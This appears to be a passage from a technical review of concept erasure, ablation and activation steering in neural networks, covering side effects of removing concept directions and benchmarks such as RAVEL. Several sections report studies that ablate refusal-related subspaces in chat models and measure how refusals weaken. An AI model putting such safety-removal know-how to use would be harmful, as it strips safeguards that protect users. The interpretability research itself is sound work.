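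When two concepts are correlated, using LEACE to remove one can also remove information needed for a task that relies on the other. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a constraint to prevent this. Its projection removes the directions in which activations covary with the unwanted concept, and leaves unchanged the directions in which they covary with a chosen task. The method protects only that task, and it can't work if both sets of directions are the same.

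*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators. Standard methods delete the whole target direction, including any part it shares with concepts that should stay. The paper's method estimates those shared parts and reduces their weight before deleting the direction. This did less damage to images of other concepts, although in some settings slightly more of the target concept remained.

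### Concepts that occur together

Ablating one concept can damage another even if the network represents them at right angles. Suppose it represents "formal" as (1, 0) and "long" as (0, 1), and that 80 percent of the formal texts in a dataset are long, compared with 20 percent of the informal ones. The difference in means between formal and informal texts is then (1, 0.6). Ablating this direction removes 26 percent of the squared length of a "long" activation and leaves 26 percent of a "formal" one, so it damages the length concept and only partly removes formality. Balancing the formal and informal groups by text length would avoid both problems.

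Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found this kind of overlap in image classifiers. The directions for "beard" and "necktie" were similar because the two often appear together in photographs of men. They therefore fitted all the concept directions at once, with the penalty

‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where each row of C is one concept's unit vector and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when all the directions are at right angles. The fitted directions became almost orthogonal and still detected their concepts nearly as well. Removing a concept with them also affected correlated concepts less.

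The penalty applies equally to overlap that comes from the data and overlap in the network itself. If the network writes along a and b, forcing the second direction to (0, 1) gives a vector that still detects the concept, but removing that vector from b leaves (0.6, 0), so part of the concept survives.

Balanced data may still not be varied enough. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) used synthetic images that combined three layouts, three shapes and two kinds of edge. They removed one of these properties with a single round of INLP and checked whether classifiers could still read the other two. The classifiers usually could if the removal had been fitted on many combinations. When only one property varied in the fitting data, for instance when the layout changed but every shape was an oval with a clean edge, removing that property sometimes damaged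 the others. Further rounds of INLP made the networks worse at all three.

It can be hard to erase one concept from an image generator without damaging related ones. According to *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026), a generator trained to forget horses may still represent them when a prompt mentions a jockey, a saddle and a racetrack. Methods that suppress this leakage make the generator worse at drawing donkeys and zebras. The damage was greater when the erasure was stronger and when the erased concept was more entangled with others.

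### How much correlation is too much?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, controlled the correlations between concepts. They used a grammar to generate 382,884 sentences, each labelled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). One positive, active, present-tense sentence about science was "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings."

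The researchers then made a pair of values, such as "science" and "positive", occur together more and more often. They trained SAEs and linear probes on the resulting activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and tested them on 1,007 sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated. Each concept's score was the correlation between its label and the output of its probe or best-matching SAE feature. A method that had learned "science or positive" instead of "science" would score lower.

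Probes did best and stayed fairly stable up to a correlation of 0.5 between concepts. Above that, most methods got worse, including the probes, but a type of SAE trained on differences between pairs of activations held up until the correlation reached 1. In principle, a few sentences that break the correlation are enough to tell two concepts apart, so the decline comes from the methods rather than from a lack of information in the data.

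Although most SAE features tracked only one concept, each concept was spread over many features, which is another case of feature splitting. A probe kept improving as it was allowed to use more features, until it had at least ten, and with one type of SAE it was still improving at 50.

These results seem to promise clean interventions, since a feature that tracks only tense ought to change only tense. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering. For each concept value, they chose the feature with the largest estimated effect on a probe at the last layer and set it to five times its highest normal activation. They then measured

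selectivity = change in the target / total change in unrelated concepts

where each change is the absolute shift in a probe's score. In 11 of 12 combinations of model, SAE type and correlation, the average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33. In the other, it was 0.62.

At a selectivity of 0.25, the unrelated changes add up to four times the intended change. They were spread over seven to nine other values, so each of those values moved, on average, about half as much as the target. A few features were much more selective.

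Raising the correlation in the training data from 0.1 to 0.9 made little difference to most of these scores, so correlated data can't be the main cause of the side effects here. The size of the intervention may have contributed, since five times the normal maximum is far outside the range the later layers usually receive. Ablation only sets a feature to zero, and Mueller and colleagues didn't test whether that is more selective.

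### Why disjoint doesn't mean independent

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. They call features disjoint if the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. This sum predicted the combined effect with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect prediction. They conclude that the features act on separate subspaces but aren't independent.

Two features can be at right angles and have effects that add up, yet changing one can still change the concept the other represents. Suppose a sentiment feature writes along (1, 0) and a tense feature writes along (0, 1). A later layer computes tense from the second coordinate, and sentiment from the first plus half of the second. Adding 2 to the tense feature raises the tense score by 2 and the sentiment score by 1. Adding 2 to both features raises the sentiment score by 3, the sum of their separate effects (2 +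 1).

Additive effects are also weaker evidence of separate subspaces than the word "disjoint" suggests. If a later layer reads along b = (0.6, 0.8) and a · b = 0.6, adding 2a raises the reading by 1.2 and adding 2b raises it by 2. Adding both raises it by 3.2, exactly the sum, even though a and b overlap. The test therefore shows that the two features don't interact, but not that they occupy separate subspaces.

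### Concepts that feed the same decision

Suppose a model recommends a film when its components for acting and plot add up to more than some threshold. As in the earlier example of refusal, deleting either direction can take the total below the threshold. If someone deletes the acting direction, the plot component doesn't change, but a good plot may no longer be enough for a recommendation. In a behavioural test, the ablation would then appear to have damaged the model's judgement of plots.

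*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) studied such effects in six chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its main data covered five kinds of request that models refuse: harmful, sexual, deceptive, copyright-infringing and policy-violating. For each kind, the researchers measured how activations differed when the model was instructed to comply and when it was instructed to follow safety policies. The two directions along which these differences varied most formed the subspace for that kind of request.

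They projected out one subspace at a time and measured the change in the decision margin, which is the log-probability of "REFUSE" minus that of "COMPLY". The table gives average absolute changes over the last 12 layers of the three smaller models.

| Model | Same kind of request | Other kinds | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 |
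| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 |

The effect on other kinds of request was 91 to 96 percent as large as on the intended kind. A change of 3.71 in the log-odds of refusing changes the odds by a factor of about 41. Removing random directions is a weak control here, as it was in earlier experiments.

The choice of subspaces probably explains much of this. Before measuring overlap, Sharma and colleagues removed the two directions most closely related to the decision to refuse or comply. But they ablated subspaces computed before this removal, so each ablation could also delete part of the signal that all five kinds of refusal share. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety direction, many refusals unrelated to safety stopped, which suggests the same kind of sharing.

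Overlap showed which pairs of concepts could affect each other, but it predicted the size of the effect poorly. Effects were weak for some pairs with high overlap and strong for some with low overlap. In Llama-3.3-70B, overlap and effect size correlated at about 0.35, so overlap accounted for only 12 percent of the variance. The correlation was about 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, and Mistral-Small-24B showed a different pattern.

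Effects also tended to be larger when the ablated subspace was at a smaller angle to the decision subspace, the span of the two directions tied to refusing or complying. The strongest effects occurred mainly when this angle was small and the overlap was high. This helps explain why the effects were often asymmetric. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected sexual and harmful requests, but removing the subspaces for those requests had little effect on deceptive ones.

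Removing one concept can damage a second more than removing the second damages the first, even though their overlap is symmetric. Suppose two concepts have directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), whose overlap (squared cosine) is 0.36, and a decision depends only on the first coordinate. Removing a from b leaves (0, 0.8), so b's contribution to the decision falls from 0.6 to 0. Removing b from a leaves (0.64, −0.48), so a's contribution falls only 36 percent, from 1 to 0.64.

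Sharma and colleagues found broadly similar patterns for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their results may not carry over directly to single-direction ablation, because removing one direction had weaker effects than removing two in their tests.

### Side effects across 67 behaviours

A shared decision is easy to find among different kinds of refusal. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of behaviours, from giving concise answers to admitting uncertainty. They steered each of three models along 47 to 52 directions and had another language model score every response from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours.

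Removing one concept had a significant side effect on the other in 33 to 50 percent of the pairs tested. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. One pattern, running from brief answers to elaborate ones, explained about 64 percent of the variation in effects, so many of these behaviours seem to depend on a shared decision about how much to explain. Response length accounted for at most 19 percent of the significant effects, so word count alone doesn't explain the pattern.

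Some pairs of concepts affected each other in opposite ways. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where each concept significantly affected the other, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs.

No symmetric measure, such as cosine similarity, can predict this, because it gives the same value for v and w as for w and v. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 percent of the variation, and the best of several related measures explained 23 percent. A low cosine with the refusal direction did not indicate that steering would leave refusals unchanged. Ong and colleagues also cite earlier work in which making steering vectors orthogonal didn't stop behaviours from interfering with each other, as expected if the interference arises later in the network.

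These results come from steering, and the scores depend on the language model used as the judge. A second language model's scores agreed closely with the judge's, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of 15 selected behaviours.

### Concepts that a later layer combines

Suppose one coordinate is 1 for a positive word and −1 for a negative word, and another is −1 if the phrase contains "not" and 1 otherwise. A later layer multiplies them to get the sentiment of the phrase, so "not bad" scores (−1) × (−1) = 1, which is positive. Deleting the coordinate for word sentiment makes the product 0 for every phrase, so the network can no longer compute phrase sentiment, even though the coordinate for "not" is intact.

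Overlap at the ablated layer doesn't predict this damage, because the phrase's sentiment has no direction there yet. If all four combinations are equally common, the phrase's sentiment is also uncorrelated with the word's sentiment. The damage appears only in later layers, which is why Wollschläger and colleagues' condition of representational independence covers every layer.

There is less direct evidence for this source of side effects than for the others. Ong and colleagues tried to forecast side effects by estimating how a steering direction v changes over the next four or five layers. They fitted a matrix W to ordinary activations and predicted the effect on a behaviour from

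(Wv)·r

where r is a probe for that behaviour at the later layer. For the strongest predicted effects, this gave the right sign 68 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. Comparing v with r directly usually did worse, so what happens between the layers matters.

But W is linear, and replacing its prediction with the measured change in activations improved the forecasts only slightly or not at all. The additive effects that Mueller and colleagues found also suggest little nonlinear interaction between the features they steered. Neither result rules out nonlinear effects that arise over more layers or in harder tasks.

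### Changing a city's continent but not its language

When two concepts are hard to separate, the cause may be the method or the network. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for comparing methods on the same task. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with at least four attributes for each.

To test the subspace a method identifies for continent, for example, the researchers run the model on a prompt about Paris and replace the activation's component in that subspace with the one from a prompt about Tokyo. The model should then answer "Asia" when the prompt asks for the continent of Paris, but still answer "French" when it asks which language people in Paris speak. The benchmark averages the success rate on the target attribute (Cause) and the success rate on the other attributes (Iso).

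The researchers tested Llama2-7B on held-out entities and prompt wordings. An intervention that did nothing would score about 50 percent, because it would fail to change the target but would disturb nothing else.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
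| Multi-task distributed alignment search | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Principal components and the sparse autoencoder did worse than no intervention. Ordinary distributed alignment search trains a subspace only to change the target attribute, with no penalty for changing other attributes too. In one case, swapping the continent subspace also changed the time zone answer 62 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to train for both goals. The multi-task version adds a loss for every other attribute that changes, averages those losses, and minimises the total:

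loss = loss on changing the target + average loss on preserving the others

This requires examples of every attribute that should stay fixed. The subspaces used about 4 percent of the activation's dimensions, roughly 160 directions, whereas single-direction ablation removes only one.

Some pairs of attributes remained entangled even with this training, notably country with language and latitude with longitude, but language and continent could be separated. All five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs, which suggests that the cause lies in the network rather than in any one method. The entanglement may not be a defect. If a model places Paris in Japan, it makes sense for it to predict that people there speak Japanese.

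The Iso score also depended on the layer. For the country attribute, it rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so the attributes would have looked more entangled if tested at layer 8.

### Training a network to keep a concept separate

Developers can also try to keep concepts separate during training. Fraser and Wielopolski's colour network had a dimension for red, but zeroing that dimension also destroyed cyan, which lay at its negative end. They then trained another network to reserve the dimension for red alone.

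For colours labelled red, training added a penalty of 1 − z·v, where z is the network's unit-length internal vector and v is the direction reserved for red. This penalty pulled red towards v. Further penalties, applied to all colours, discouraged any positive or negative component in that dimension. Training weighted these further penalties more heavily at first, to clear the dimension, and then shifted towards pulling red into it. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples carried a label.

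Zeroing the reserved dimension raised the error for red by 0.34, about as much as in the earlier network, but left the error for cyan unchanged. The new network also had an extra internal dimension and more layers, so the penalties may not be the only reason cyan was unaffected.

The researchers trained 60 of these networks and reported the most selective of those with the best trade-offs. They measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error after the ablation. The R² averaged 0.86 across the 60 networks, with a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.98 for the one they reported, so a typical run was less selective. They haven't tried the method on a language model, where few concepts would have clear boundaries and a known opposite, as red does.

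### Evidence of little damage

Removing one direction does almost no harm in some broad tests. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) removed the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 2.1 percent of its original value in every model. It was equally stable when they removed random directions.

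This rules out general damage to the models' knowledge, but it is only weak evidence that the ablation was selective. The same ablation changed how the models answered when asked whether they had meant an earlier response, which MMLU doesn't measure. A large loss in one subject can also have little effect on the average. If MMLU's 57 subjects were equal in size, a model that fell from 80 percent to guessing at 25 percent in one of them would lose only about one point overall.

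A closer test covers subjects similar to the removed one. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which edits a model to erase its knowledge of a subject, uses this kind of test alongside MMLU. After erasing Harry Potter, for example, it tests the model on other famous fantasy novels. It also checks whether the model still writes fluently and follows instructions.

A method that seems more selective may just be weaker. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) found that the intended effect and the side effects of steering generally grow together. On both models it tested, no steering method changed the target behaviour more than a written instruction did without causing more side effects overall. To compare methods fairly, researchers can remove different fractions of the component along each direction and measure the side effects when the target behaviour has changed by the same amount.
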